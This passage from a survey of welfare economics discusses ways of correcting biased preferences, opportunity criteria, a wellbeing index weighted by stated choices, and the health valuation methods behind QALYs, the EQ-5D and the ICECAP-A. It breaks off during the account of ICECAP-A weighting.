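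Many behavioural economists have tried to correct preferences by removing the effects of psychological biases. In a method that Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues proposed in 2001, researchers estimate from a person's choices how heavily she weighs losses and how far she distorts probabilities, then take both effects out and rank her options by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an efficient boiler is equally likely to save its buyer €1,500 or to cost her €1,000 on balance, and she counts each euro lost as heavily as two euros gained. She values the boiler at

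0.5 × 1,500 − 2 × 0.5 × 1,000 = −250

and turns it down. If a researcher treats her attitude to losses as a bias and removes it, the value becomes 750 − 500 = +250, and the corrected preference is for buying. But she understood the offer perfectly well. She may simply mind losing money more than she enjoys gaining it.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise this whole line of research, arguing that economists who purify preferences picture each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's real preferences. Psychologists have found no such agent, nor is there any reason to assume that removing a person's biases would leave a complete and consistent set of preferences.

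Thoma turns this into a dilemma. If the corrected preferences already exist in the person's mind, she must be acting against her own better judgement whenever her choices are inconsistent, and the flat-hunter clearly need not be doing that. If they are only preferences she would have in better circumstances, it is unclear why they should count as hers. Thoma responds by treating preferences as the product of more basic desires, such as those for space or a short journey to work. A correction respects the person if it brings her preferences into line with the basic desires she already has. This works well for Leila, whose desire to stay alive counts decisively against the lemonade.

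It works less well for the flat-hunter. Thoma grants that she ought to break the circle, because an estate agent could charge her a fee for each move from C to D to E and back to C. But her desires for space, a short commute and nearby woods may not be exact enough to determine which of her three preferences she should drop. Thoma argues that although she ought to have precise preferences, it does not follow that there is already a precise fact about what is best for her. This seems right, and better data would not help, because there is nothing more for the researcher to discover.

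Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification without relying on an inner agent. When someone shows different preferences in different contexts, we favour the one that fits best with the rest of their attitudes. If a man always takes cake in the canteen but is training for a marathon and regrets the cake afterwards, his preference for fruit fits his other attitudes better. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* objects that this works only if the other attitudes stay the same. Moving the cake in a canteen will not change them, but closing a city centre to cars may change how much people like being outdoors or mind a slower journey. Rekha's case is difficult for the same reason. Her preference about school may fit everything else she wants because the same village shaped all her preferences.

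### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious way of correcting preferences, which Bernheim summarised in a lecture, *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008). The analyst first records what someone chooses in many different circumstances and discards the choices that are demonstrably mistaken. A choice counts as a mistake only if it depends on a misunderstanding of the options that conflicts with the information available to the person, and she would have chosen differently without that misunderstanding. The analyst then treats one option as better for her than another only if, in the remaining choices, she never chooses the other when both are available.

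Thoma applies the rule to a cafeteria. A vegetarian customer with a sweet tooth avoids the mince pies because she wrongly thinks they contain meat, so the analyst ignores those choices. She never takes liquorice, wherever the staff put it, so under the rule any other snack is better for her than liquorice. But she sometimes picks chocolate over a banana and sometimes a banana over chocolate, depending on which is easier to reach, so the rule doesn't rank the two. One may still be better for her, but her choices don't determine which.

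The rule can also yield a range of values. In an example that *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* takes from Bernheim, a man has two standing tickets for a football match. He would sell them for €20 when he is thinking about his career and for €30 when he is thinking about the game. He would want €100 if he wrongly believed they were for seats, but the analyst discards that figure as a mistake. So the tickets are worth between €20 and €30 to him. Getting them for him at €10 would make him better off, but the rule does not settle whether getting them at €25 would. If the boiler buyer's attitude to losses varies with the circumstances, the range for the boiler runs from −€250 to +€250, and we cannot even say whether making her buy it would be good or bad for her.

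Bernheim accepts that his approach may not be very discerning where inconsistency is widespread, and he considers it intellectually honest to admit this. Thoma defends the approach for the same reason, because it doesn't require the analyst to invent preferences that people lack. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, object that it provides no clear way to tell which choices are mistakes. For example, given what doctors know about alcohol, it is unclear whether every glass of wine is a mistake or only those drunk by people unaware of the medical evidence.

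I would add adaptive preferences to the difficulties, if only because the rule gives such a definite answer about them. Rekha would choose to stay at home in every situation where anyone is likely to observe her, so under this rule staying at home is unambiguously better for her.

### Fumagalli's defence of informed preferences

Fumagalli thinks that these criticisms succeed against theories of actual and ideal preferences but not against the theory of informed preferences. He answers five objections, of which four bear on mistakes. (The fifth is that economists should replace the concept of preference altogether.)

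Fumagalli answers the inner-rational-agent objection by saying that a preference counts as informed if it meets certain conditions, such as resting on accurate information and not forming a cycle with the person's other preferences. An analyst can check these conditions, for example with Bernheim and Rangel's rule, without assuming that any particular psychological process produced the preference. Fumagalli adds that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying ill-informed ones. This claim is less persuasive, because it is close to trivial if informed preferences determine what counts as a payoff, and if something else does, the theory has a second standard of welfare.

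Other critics say that even if people have informed preferences, nobody can reconstruct them, because conflicting preferences can usually be reconciled in several ways. Fumagalli replies that people's choices rarely conflict that badly. Researchers can work from the choices that are consistent and from other evidence, such as factual questions that test whether someone understood the options and eye-tracking data on whether she looked at them all. Experiments also suggest that people who notice that their choices are circular are often willing to revise them. Where the evidence still conflicts, researchers can set upper and lower bounds on what something is worth to her. This is a good answer to the claim that reconstruction always fails. But by settling for bounds, Fumagalli accepts that there will often be no single corrected preference, which is most of what Thoma argues.

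The third objection, from Richard Kraut, is to the theory's central claim. He denies that something is good for a person simply because she wants it, however well informed and reflective she is. Fumagalli replies that a preference theorist need not list everything that contributes to welfare, and can accept that many goods do so by satisfying preferences. He adds that people's informed preferences usually concern things that most theories count as good for them, and that every theory of welfare has disputed cases. All of this is true, but it doesn't answer Kraut's question of why being wanted makes a thing good. Someone who thinks that people want things because they are good would also expect informed preferences to be mostly for things that those theories count as good.

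Finally, critics complain that economists use "preference" to mean sometimes a pattern of choices and sometimes a state of mind. Fumagalli thinks that different conceptions can suit different models and policies. That is reasonable for forecasting, but harder to accept in a theory of what welfare is. The solicitor who pursues a partnership she feels no enthusiasm for prefers it in the first sense but not the second, and the theorist has to say whether getting it is good for her.

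### Treating preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, instead conclude from mistaken preferences that welfare is not preference satisfaction at all. They argue that economists can still use preferences, because preferences are reliable indicators of what is good for people who are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve those interests.

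Leila fails the second condition, so her choice of lemonade is poor evidence about her welfare. The first condition handles many of the cases that make the scope of preference theories difficult to define. Hausman imagines a woman, Abigail, who prefers that the Republicans win the Senate while rightly believing that the result will not affect her interests. A preference theorist has to find a principled way to exclude that preference when assessing her welfare. On the evidential view, neither Abigail's preference nor the traveller's hope that the stranger would recover is evidence about the person's own welfare.

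Hausman and McPherson also hold that this makes welfare economics independent of any philosophical theory of wellbeing. Economists with different theories can rely on the same preferences, much as people who disagree about what illness is can use the same thermometer.

Alexander Sarch replied in 2015 that the reliability of the evidence still has to be shown. Just as checking a thermometer requires some other way of telling how hot things are, checking whether preferences are a reliable guide to welfare requires some other way of telling how well people are doing. It is hard to see how we could have one without a theory of welfare. Fumagalli agrees, and adds that the view applies to rather few choices, since Hausman has acknowledged that people often fail to meet the conditions.

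Defenders can say that we know a good deal about welfare without a theory. Almost everyone agrees that chronic pain and loneliness are bad for people, and we could check preferences against such platitudes. That would be enough to show that Leila was a poor judge of lemonade. It would help much less with the questions for which economists most want preferences, such as how much pain it is worth bearing to live near one's family, because the platitudes don't cover such trade-offs. The same problem arises with Rekha. To discount her preference about school, we would have to say that she is a bad judge of her own interests, and someone who believes that education is good for everybody will find this much easier to say than someone who doesn't.

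### Opportunity instead of satisfaction

Sugden proposes judging changes by the opportunities they give people instead of by how far they satisfy people's preferences. On his opportunity criterion, a change is good for someone if she keeps all her existing options and gains something that she "might conceivably want to choose". If a canteen that serves soup and salad starts serving curry as well, at no extra cost, its customers have more opportunity. This is true even if they choose inconsistently or the position of the curry affects how many people take it.

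This is part of a larger view about whom economists should advise. Sugden addresses citizens themselves, rather than a planner who wants to improve their lives, and wants to show each of them that some arrangement is in her interest. He also thinks of a person as treating her past, present and future actions as her own, whether or not she now wishes she had acted differently. On this view, it is in her interest to be able to satisfy whatever preferences she comes to have, so nobody needs to work out which of them are her true ones.

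Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, replies that Sugden cannot measure what he wants economists to promote. Sugden's criterion ranks two sets of options only when one contains everything in the other. If the canteen replaces the salad with curry, the criterion cannot rank the two menus. Most policies raise the same problem because they remove some options. A free school gives a family a new option, but the taxes that pay for it remove others.

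Counting options doesn't help much, because a second brand of identical bottled water adds less to someone's opportunities than a first vegetarian meal. The analyst has to judge how different the options are and how much the differences matter. Fumagalli argues that this is hard to do reliably without consulting people's preferences, which Sugden has ruled out. Opportunity may be valuable even if nobody can measure it, but a policymaker choosing between the school and lower taxes would then have to decide on some other basis.

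Mistakes are a problem for Sugden too. Putting the poisoned lemonade on sale adds something Leila might want to choose, at least as she would describe it. He can exclude it as fraud, but Lecouteux and Mitrouchev point out that he has no decisive test for separating fraud from clever marketing. A baker who puts her best cakes in the window seems to be doing nothing wrong. The case is less clear for a supermarket that pumps scent through its aisles to alter its customers' moods, or a shop that sells to addicts who wish they could stop.

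### The cost in non-paternalism

An analyst can correct a plain factual error with almost no paternalism. If Leila doesn't know that drinking her lemonade would kill her, the analyst can judge it bad for her because she wants to stay alive. Removing inconsistencies that her own desires don't resolve is more paternalistic, since the analyst must then choose for her. Thoma suspects that such choices are seldom arbitrary. Advocates of nudging tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier snack, and methods that remove biases from risky choices tend to push people towards neutrality about risk. There may be good reasons to favour health, but an analyst who relies on them is no longer deferring to the person. Thoma advises analysts either to accept that some comparisons have no answer or to admit that their measure includes other people's values and put those values under democratic control.

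Lecouteux and Mitrouchev explain why economists did not always face this choice. If people chose the same way in every context, an economist could treat every choice as authoritative and still have one stable ranking of what is good for each person. When choices vary with context, the economist has to give up either the authority of people's choices or the stable ranking, or else leave out the inconsistent choices. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest deferring to a person's choice only if she knows about the irrelevant influences on it. A researcher could, for example, show people both descriptions of the disease programmes before asking them to choose. This treats people as capable of correcting themselves and departs little from non-paternalism. But Lecouteux and Mitrouchev recognise that knowing about an influence is not always enough, because an addict may know exactly what is driving his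 choice.

Kolmar (2026), in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, argues that any method of inferring welfare from behaviour that is definite enough to rank people's situations includes claims about what is good for them whatever their attitudes. The analyst has to decide, among other things, what counts as a separate option and which preferences are relevant, and people often lack experience of the alternatives. The argument has some force. If a diner chooses differently in a pretty restaurant and an ugly one, her choices are inconsistent only if the same meal counts as the same option in both places. But the analyst could ask her whether the decor matters to her. Relying on her answer is not neutral, since it gives her opinion special authority, but it hardly amounts to telling her what is good for her regardless of what she thinks.

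The evidential view gives up non-paternalism as an account of welfare, because a person's own standards no longer settle what is good for her. One can still keep non-paternalism as a rule for governments. Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius argue that a policy must respect people's values to be legitimate, whatever welfare turns out to be. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* builds on this by letting other evidence decide only within the range people's preferences leave open. A trial showing that owners of the boiler fare better could settle whether to favour it for a buyer whose valuations run from −€250 to +€250, but could not justify imposing it on someone who would reject it in every context. In practice, this approach may defer to people more than a theory of ideal preferences, which could favour something the actual person would never choose.

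Sugden's criterion is the least paternalistic of all, since nobody judges anyone's preferences. Under it, even Rekha gains an opportunity if a school opens that her family can use at no cost, whether or not she ever wants to go. But if she does go, we cannot use the criterion to determine whether her life is better for it, or by how much.

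## A wellbeing index weighted by stated choices

In April 2011 the UK's Office for National Statistics began asking people in a large household survey how satisfied they were with their lives, how happy and how anxious they had felt the day before, and how worthwhile they felt the things they did were. These answers don't cover everything people want, or show how many points of anxiety should cancel out a point of life satisfaction. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014) proposed solving both problems by measuring many aspects of people's lives and weighting them according to hypothetical choices. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2015), the same economists doubted that the four British questions, or any other small set from the academic literature, would be enough.

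### Do people choose what they expect to make them happier?

Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball had already studied this question with Alex Rees-Jones. In experiments published in 2012, they described pairs of options, such as a job with reasonable hours and a better-paid one that left less time for sleep. Respondents said which option they would choose and which they expected to make them happier or more satisfied with their lives. The two answers usually agreed, but the exceptions were systematic. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain people's choices, even after the researchers accounted for how happy people expected to be.

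Those choices were hypothetical, so the four researchers also studied a real one. They surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital training programmes they hoped to join. The students predicted how happy and how satisfied they would be in each programme, and rated features such as its prestige. Their rankings implied quite different trade-offs between these features than their predicted happiness did. Predicted life satisfaction came closer to the rankings, but a gap remained. Some students apparently wanted things other than satisfaction during their training, since bad forecasting cannot explain a gap between their choices and their own forecasts.

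Even so, some economists use life satisfaction to find out what people prefer. Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq proposed this in 2009, and *Measuring individual well-being* applies the idea to a British survey that followed the same people over time. Suppose people's satisfaction rises by 0.4 points when their health improves by one step, and by 0.2 points when their income rises by 10%. A researcher could infer that a step in health is worth about two 10% rises in income. This method has the advantage of using data on how people actually live, so respondents don't have to imagine hypothetical situations.

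In *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, Adler (2013) objects that people differ both in their preferences and in how they use the answer scale. If two neighbours have the same income and health and one answers 6 while the other answers 8, the first may care more about something she lacks, or she may give high scores less readily. Following people over time deals with lasting habits of this kind, because a researcher can compare each person's answers with her own earlier ones. But it doesn't help if someone lowers her standards after falling ill. She might go on answering 7, and the researcher would conclude that health matters little to her, even if she would give up a great deal to recover.

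Adler considers stated-preference surveys a much better way to measure preferences. The medical student data give his view some support, because the same students' reported satisfaction and choices implied different trade-offs. Researchers who want to know how people trade health against income therefore have good reason to ask them directly.

### Deriving the index

The derivation begins with the way economists measure consumption. Suppose a person's utility u depends on the quantities of the goods she consumes, c_1 to c_M. If the quantities change slightly, her utility changes by approximately

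Δu ≈ Σ_m (∂u/∂c_m) × Δc_m

where ∂u/∂c_m is the marginal utility of good m, or how fast her utility rises as she gets more of it. Nobody can observe marginal utilities, but prices can stand in for them. If a book costs five times as much as a coffee and she buys some of each, then one more book must be worth about five more coffees to her, or she would have spent her money differently. Statisticians can therefore multiply each quantity by its price in a base year and add up the results, which is roughly how they calculate real GDP. For small changes, the total rises and falls in proportion to her utility.

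Benjamin and colleagues replace the goods with fundamental aspects of wellbeing, w_1 to w_J, such as health and freedom. Coffee and books now matter only through their effects on these aspects. The approximation has the same form:

Δu ≈ Σ_j (∂u/∂w_j) × Δw_j

If b_j is the marginal utility of aspect j in a base period, the index is

Index = Σ_j b_j × w_j

To calculate the index, a government would need the level of each aspect and its weight. It could measure the levels with questions like the British ones. Family happiness has no price, so researchers would have to estimate the weights from stated preferences. They would update these estimates regularly, as statisticians update prices.

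Suppose Nadia cares about her health and her choir, with weights of 3 and 1. On scales from 0 to 10, her health rises from 6 to 6.5 while the choir falls from 7 to 6. Her index rises from 3 × 6 + 7 = 25 to 3 × 6.5 + 6 = 25.5, so she is slightly better off. Weights of 30 and 10 would represent the same trade-offs and take her from 250 to 255. Only the relative marginal utilities matter, meaning how much a small improvement in one aspect is worth to her compared with a small improvement in another.

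Fixed weights work for small changes because a smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance. Economists call preferences with this property locally linear. If the utility of the person who can enjoy music only when she is well is health × music, then when her health is 8 and her music is 5, the marginal utility of health is 5 and that of music is 8. If health rises by 0.1 and music falls by 0.1, the weights give a change of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the true change is −0.31. But if her health fell to 1, the marginal utility of music would fall from 8 to 1, and the old weight on music would be eight times too high.

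Local linearity also makes the survey practical, because researchers can ask about as few as two aspects at a time. They don't have to ask people to rank complete descriptions of lives, whose number grows exponentially with the number of aspects. People can probably also judge small changes to their present lives more reliably than very different lives.

### When a life changes a lot

Suppose a person's utility is √(w_1 × w_2) and both aspects start at 4. Both marginal utilities are then ½, so the index is ½w_1 + ½w_2, which is also 4 at the start. The table shows what happens if she moves to other situations and researchers keep the original weights.

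| New situation | Index | Utility | Compared with (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4.5) | 3.75 | 3.67 | Worse off |
| (1, 8) | 4.5 | 2.83 | Worse off |
| (2, 8) | 5 | 4 | Equally well off |
| (3, 8) | 5.5 | 4.90 | Better off |

In the second row, the index rises even though she is much worse off. With these weights, gaining a unit of the second aspect always offsets losing a unit of the first, but for her this is true only near (4, 4). Once the first aspect has fallen to 1, she would need far more of the second to make up for any further loss.

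If her preferences are convex, meaning that a mixture of two equally good situations is at least as good as either, a fall in the index means that she is worse off, however far she has moved from (4, 4). The situations she considers as good as (4, 4) then form a curve that bends towards zero. The line of situations with an index of 4 touches this curve at (4, 4) and otherwise lies below it, so everything below the line is worse than (4, 4). A rise in the index is less informative, because she may end up above the curve, on it or below it.

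A new survey can sometimes show whether she is better off. At (3, 8), her weights would be about 0.816 and 0.306, giving an index of 4.90 at (3, 8) and 4.49 at (4, 4). Going back to (4, 4) would lower the index, so she must be better off at (3, 8). At (1, 8), however, the weights would be about 1.414 and 0.177, giving an index of 2.83 at (1, 8) and 6.36 at (4, 4). Going back would raise the index, just as leaving did under the old weights, so we cannot tell from the two surveys which situation she prefers. Surveys at points along the way might help if each step gave a clear answer.

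Preferences may not be convex either. Someone might rather excel at either music or medicine than be middling at both. If her utility is w_1² + w_2², her weights at (4, 4) are again equal, and a move to (7, 0) lowers the index from 4 to 3.5 while raising her utility from 32 to 49. Many people's lives may be stable enough that these problems don't matter from one year to the next. But they matter for people who lose a job or fall seriously ill, and a government has particular reason to track those people's wellbeing.

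### The survey

In theory, the list of aspects should include everything people have preferences about, without listing anything twice. Nobody has such a list, so Benjamin and colleagues made theirs as long as they practically could. According to the article's web appendix (2013), eleven research assistants searched 34 articles and four books for aspects, and Benjamin and colleagues added some of their own. They divided some familiar goods into narrower aspects. Religion, for example, became 15 aspects that many non-religious people also value, such as having people around who share one's beliefs and interests. They left out freedom from death because nobody can currently have it.

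The final list has 136 aspects, of which 113 concern the respondent's own life and 23 concern society. Personal choices used the 113 personal aspects. Policy votes used 131, made up of the 23 social aspects and 108 personal ones reworded so that, for example, "your health" became "people's health". Van der Deijl (2017), in *The Measurement of Wellbeing in Economics*, gives the total as 129. This seems to be a miscount, since the first draft (2012) and the published article both have 136, and 129 doesn't match the number used in either type of question.

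In December 2011, 7,391 American adults recruited by a market research firm began the survey online, and 5,397 finished it. The main analysis covers the 4,608 who took at least eight minutes, because the fastest respondents' answers implied very different weights from everyone else's. The sample was not representative. For example, 6% of those analysed were Hispanic, compared with 15% of the population.

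Each respondent saw 30 pairs of options. Eleven were personal choices, five were the policy votes analysed in the article, and the other 14 were exploratory. In a personal choice, for example, Option 1 might improve the respondent's health over the next four years, while Option 2 would make her family happier. A table listed two, three, four or six aspects, chosen at random, and showed whether each would be slightly, somewhat or much higher under one of the options. Respondents were to assume everything else was equal. They then said which option they preferred and how strongly (slightly, somewhat or much). In the policy votes, they imagined a national ballot on changes that would affect everyone.

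The random assignment allowed the researchers to separate the influence of each aspect with a regression. They coded the strength of the stated preference from −1, for much preferring Option 1, to +1, for much preferring Option 2, and coded the differences between the options in the same way. Suppose Option 2 is much better for the wellbeing of the respondent and her family, which has a coefficient of 0.46, and Option 1 is much better for her financial security, which has a coefficient of 0.34. The predicted answer is

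0.46 − 0.34 − 0.02 = 0.10

where the −0.02 reflects a slight general leaning towards Option 1. This is close to 0.14, the code for slightly preferring Option 2.

Respondents did not distinguish much between large and small improvements. The researchers estimated that "slightly higher" had 75% of the effect of "much higher", and "somewhat higher" had 83%. People may have understood the three phrases to mean similar amounts, or the first part of an improvement may matter most. They may also have paid more attention to which option an aspect favoured than to the size of the difference. If so, the coefficients mostly show how important people think each aspect is in general, but the index requires the value of a small improvement from where they are now.

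Ideally, researchers would first measure each person's current level of each aspect of wellbeing and then describe small changes in the same units. Benjamin and colleagues wanted only to show that the weights could be estimated, so they didn't measure the levels, and their survey produced weights but no index for any individual.

### What respondents chose

The table gives some of the coefficients. A dash means that the aspect did not appear in that type of choice.

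| Aspect | Personal choices | Policy votes |
|---|---|---|
| Overall wellbeing of you and your family | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Happiness of your family | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Health | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Being a good, moral person and living by your values | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Financial security | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Having many options and the freedom to choose | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| How happy you feel | 0.26 | 0.23 |
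| Freedom from pain | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Not feeling anxious | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Place on a ladder from worst to best possible life | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Social status | −0.06 | – |
| Power over other people | −0.09 | – |
| Freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power | – | 0.39 |

Life satisfaction came eleventh among the 108 personal aspects that appeared in both types of choice, well behind health and family. This may not be further evidence that people want more than satisfaction. Someone who cared only about her life satisfaction would have no reason to prefer better health to a happier family if she believed that both options would leave her satisfaction unchanged. But respondents may not have imagined this, since it is hard to picture one's health improving while one's satisfaction stays exactly the same. The medical students' choices are better evidence on this point.

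The researchers had expected the ladder question to do well, but its coefficient is less than a third as large as that of life satisfaction, which seems to be about much the same thing. Perhaps people take the ladder question to be about rank. The two questions would get very different weights, even though a government might treat them as interchangeable.

The result for status is also puzzling, because expected social status helped explain people's choices in the 2012 experiments, but respondents here were slightly averse to it. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that people reported the preferences they would like to have. They call the assumption that stated preferences are unbiased "surely wrong", but still think it better to rely on respondents than on experts. *The Case of Stated Preferences and Social Well-Being Indices* (2022) likewise describes the method as non-paternalistic but warns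 of its difficulties.

In the policy votes, respondents gave relatively more weight to freedom and protection from abuse. Freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power had the largest coefficient. Society helping the poor and others who struggle had a coefficient of 0.30, compared with 0.17 for average national income. These votes are harder to use in an index of one person's welfare, because people may vote for what they think is good for the country rather than what is good for them.

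The personal choices have a similar problem. Three of the four largest coefficients are for aspects that involve the respondent's family or moral conduct, and the survey does not show how much she wants these things for her own sake.

All the coefficients come from pooling, which estimates one set of weights as if a single person had given all the answers. In theory, pooling is justified only if respondents make the same trade-offs and use the answer scales in the same way. Benjamin and colleagues pooled everyone because they had few answers from each person, but they advise governments against doing this. They suggest giving some people a survey long enough to estimate their individual weights, then looking for characteristics, such as age, that identify people with similar preferences.

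For personal choices, the correlations between different groups' coefficients within the sample ranged from 0.86, for liberals and moderates, to 0.91, for men and women. Some differences were still large. A sense of purpose ranked ninth among people who attended religious services at least monthly and 72nd among the rest. Opinions on policy diverged more. Liberals ranked the condition of animals, nature and the environment first, while conservatives ranked it 113th.

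Benjamin and colleagues think the similarities between groups' average weights may make pooling sensible in practice. But similar averages do not show that the people within each group are similar. If half of all men and half of all women cared only about health, and the rest cared only about their families, men and women would have identical average weights, but those weights would not fit anyone.

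### Counting the same thing twice

An index of all 136 aspects would count many things more than once. The list includes how much you enjoy your life, how much you like it and how fulfilling it is, and a person whose life improved in one of these ways would probably report an improvement in all three. Aspects that merely tend to change together are different. Health and financial security may both suffer when someone is too ill to work, but a person who regains both has gained two things.

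Benjamin and colleagues propose a test for overlap between aspects of wellbeing. Suppose people value a rise in life satisfaction at 0.7 times some fixed improvement in health, and a rise in the feeling that their activities are worthwhile at 0.6 times that improvement. If the two have nothing in common, people should value both rises together at 1.3. If they value the combination at only 0.9, then 0.4 of the value is common to both, and an index that used both weights would count it twice. For small changes, the test works even if each aspect makes the other more valuable. It requires respondents to understand the combined rise correctly, and the researchers had not yet developed wording to ensure this.

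Van der Deijl doubts that finding an overlap would show how to remove it. Feeling pleasure is arguably part of being healthy, but many pleasures have nothing to do with health, so dropping either aspect would lose something. He adds that people may understand an aspect differently depending on what appears beside it. For example, "the happiness of your family" may mean something different when the alternative is more pleasure in your own life than when the alternative is the overall wellbeing of you and your family.

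When Benjamin and colleagues left out the choices involving broad judgements such as life satisfaction, the coefficients of the other 94 personal aspects hardly changed (correlation 0.99), so the broad aspects probably did not distort the other estimates much. But an index that adds the weighted aspects together could still count the same improvement several times, even if each weight is accurate on its own.

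A short list taken from a philosophical theory would have less overlap, but it would let the philosopher decide what can count as good for people. Even the long list isn't fully unrestricted. It leaves out Owen's football club, as well as racist and similar aims, mostly because nobody proposes them as parts of wellbeing in the works the team consulted.

Governments would need a shorter survey in any case. Benjamin and colleagues suggest tracking the full index for a few rounds and then choosing the handful of questions that best predict it. These need not cover the aspects people care about most, since an aspect that never changes doesn't help predict changes in the index. The weights would also differ, because each question would partly stand in for omitted ones. If anxiety usually rose when people's family relationships got worse, a question about anxiety might get a heavy weight in the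 short index even though people cared much more about their families. The researchers would have to check the short index against the full one from time to time, because the connection between anxiety and family relationships might change even if nobody's preferences did.

### Why the index compares only one person's situations

Even if a government solved these problems and estimated separate weights for everyone, it could not use the index to compare Nadia with Owen, because Jevons's multiplier applies to the weights. Nadia's choices fit weights of 30 and 10 as well as they fit 3 and 1, so the index cannot show whether she has gained more than Owen or which of them is better off.

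Van der Deijl classifies the index as ordinal even for one person, which is right for large changes but a little too strict for small ones. Squaring the utility function √(w_1 × w_2) keeps the person's ranking the same and changes her marginal utilities at (4, 4) from ½ and ½ to 4 and 4, so their ratio stays the same. If one small change from her present situation would raise her index by 0.1 and another by 0.2, the second is as good for her as the first would be at twice the size. This holds only for changes from the same starting point, so the index cannot show whether a gain she made when her life was going badly was bigger than one she made when it was going well.

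Benjamin and colleagues mention two ways to get a national figure. One is to treat the whole population as a single representative person, which ignores the differences between people. The other is to include money among the aspects, convert each person's change into dollars and add up the dollars. This counts a dollar's worth of improvement equally whether it goes to a rich person or a poor one. Van der Deijl points out that without some assumption of this kind, a government could use the index only to apply the Pareto principle.

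## One set of population weights for everyone: QALYs and the ICECAP-A

A health service can't limit itself to changes that everyone prefers. Money it spends on migraine drugs can't also go to cancer drugs, so it has to compare what the two groups of patients would gain. Many health economists conclude that public decisions need a common scale, and that its weights should come from the average preferences of the public. Two patients who report the same problems then get the same score, whatever their own priorities are.

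In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether treatments are good value for the NHS. Its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains that the values NICE uses should be obtained by asking a representative sample of the UK population to make choices.

### Trading years of life for health

NICE measures the benefits of treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in a health state valued at 0.5 counts as half a QALY.

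Patients describe their health in a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. In the current version, EuroQol's *Health Questionnaire* (2009), they tick one box under each of five headings: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The boxes run from 1, for no problems, to 5, for extreme problems or being unable to do something. Someone whose only problems are slight trouble walking and severe anxiety is in health state 21114, one of 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states. A value set converts each state into a number. ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) explains that the calculation starts from 1, for full health, and subtracts an amount for each problem. If the value set subtracted 0.05 for slight trouble walking and 0.30 for severe anxiety (invented figures), this person's state would have a value of 0.65.

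The amounts come from interviews using a method called time trade-off. The interviewer asks a member of the public to imagine living in some state for ten years and then dying, and offers a shorter life in full health instead. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the respondent finds the two equally good. If she is indifferent between ten years in the state and seven in full health, its value v is given by

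10 × v = 7 × 1, so v = 0.7

Some respondents would rather die at once than spend ten years in a very bad state. Being dead has a value of 0, so the state's value for them is negative. To measure it, the interviewer describes a life of ten years in full health followed by ten years in the bad state. If a respondent thinks this life is only as good as six years in full health, the state's value v is −0.4, because 10 + 10v = 6.

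The calculation assumes that the value of a period of life is its length multiplied by the quality of each year. If so, the respondent who gave up three years out of ten should also give up six out of twenty. But a respondent whose daughter will finish school in eight years may refuse any life too short for her to see it. Her answer will then be at least 0.8, however bad the state is. People may also care less about distant years, which makes the last three years easier to give up. If each year matters 5% less to the first respondent than the one before, seven healthy years are worth 6.03 times as much to her as the first year alone, and ten are worth 8.03 times as much. The state's value to her is then 6.03/8.03, or about 0.75, rather than 0.7.

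Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, derived the latest British values from interviews with 1,200 adults. Each respondent valued ten health states. The interviews covered 102 states in all, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate values for the remaining states the EQ-5D-5L describes. They excluded answers that respondents said they would reconsider, which mildly corrects people's preferences by their own judgment.

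With these values, NICE can compare very different treatments. Raising someone's health from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years produces one QALY, the same as giving someone else an extra year in full health. If either treatment costs £30,000 more than the existing one, it costs £30,000 per QALY. NICE recently raised its threshold to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY, so both would fall within it.

### From health to capabilities

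A wheelchair may do little for an older woman's health but make her much more independent, and a measure limited to health can miss most of this benefit. *Scoring the ICECAP* (Flynn, Huynh et al., 2013) presents the ICECAP-A as a broader measure that draws on Amartya Sen's capability approach, which assesses how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be.

The questionnaire's developers began with 36 interviews about what mattered in people's lives, according to *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*, and held another 18 to settle the wording. They arrived at five capabilities:

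- stability, or being able to feel settled and secure
- attachment, or being able to have love, friendship and support
- autonomy, or being able to be independent
- achievement, or being able to achieve and progress
- enjoyment, or being able to have enjoyment and pleasure

Each ICECAP-A attribute has four levels, from 1 for no capability to 4 for full capability. The attribute labels are broad. For example, *Are Quality-Adjusted Life Years a Good Proxy Measure of Individual Capabilities?* reports that the people who wanted autonomy wanted to be their own person and not a liability to others.

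Flynn and colleagues used best-worst scaling to find the weights. They showed each respondent 16 imaginary lives, each with a given level of each of the five capabilities, and asked for the best and the worst thing about each life. Someone might pick full achievement as the best thing about a life and very little attachment as the worst. The main analysis uses the answers of 413 British adults.

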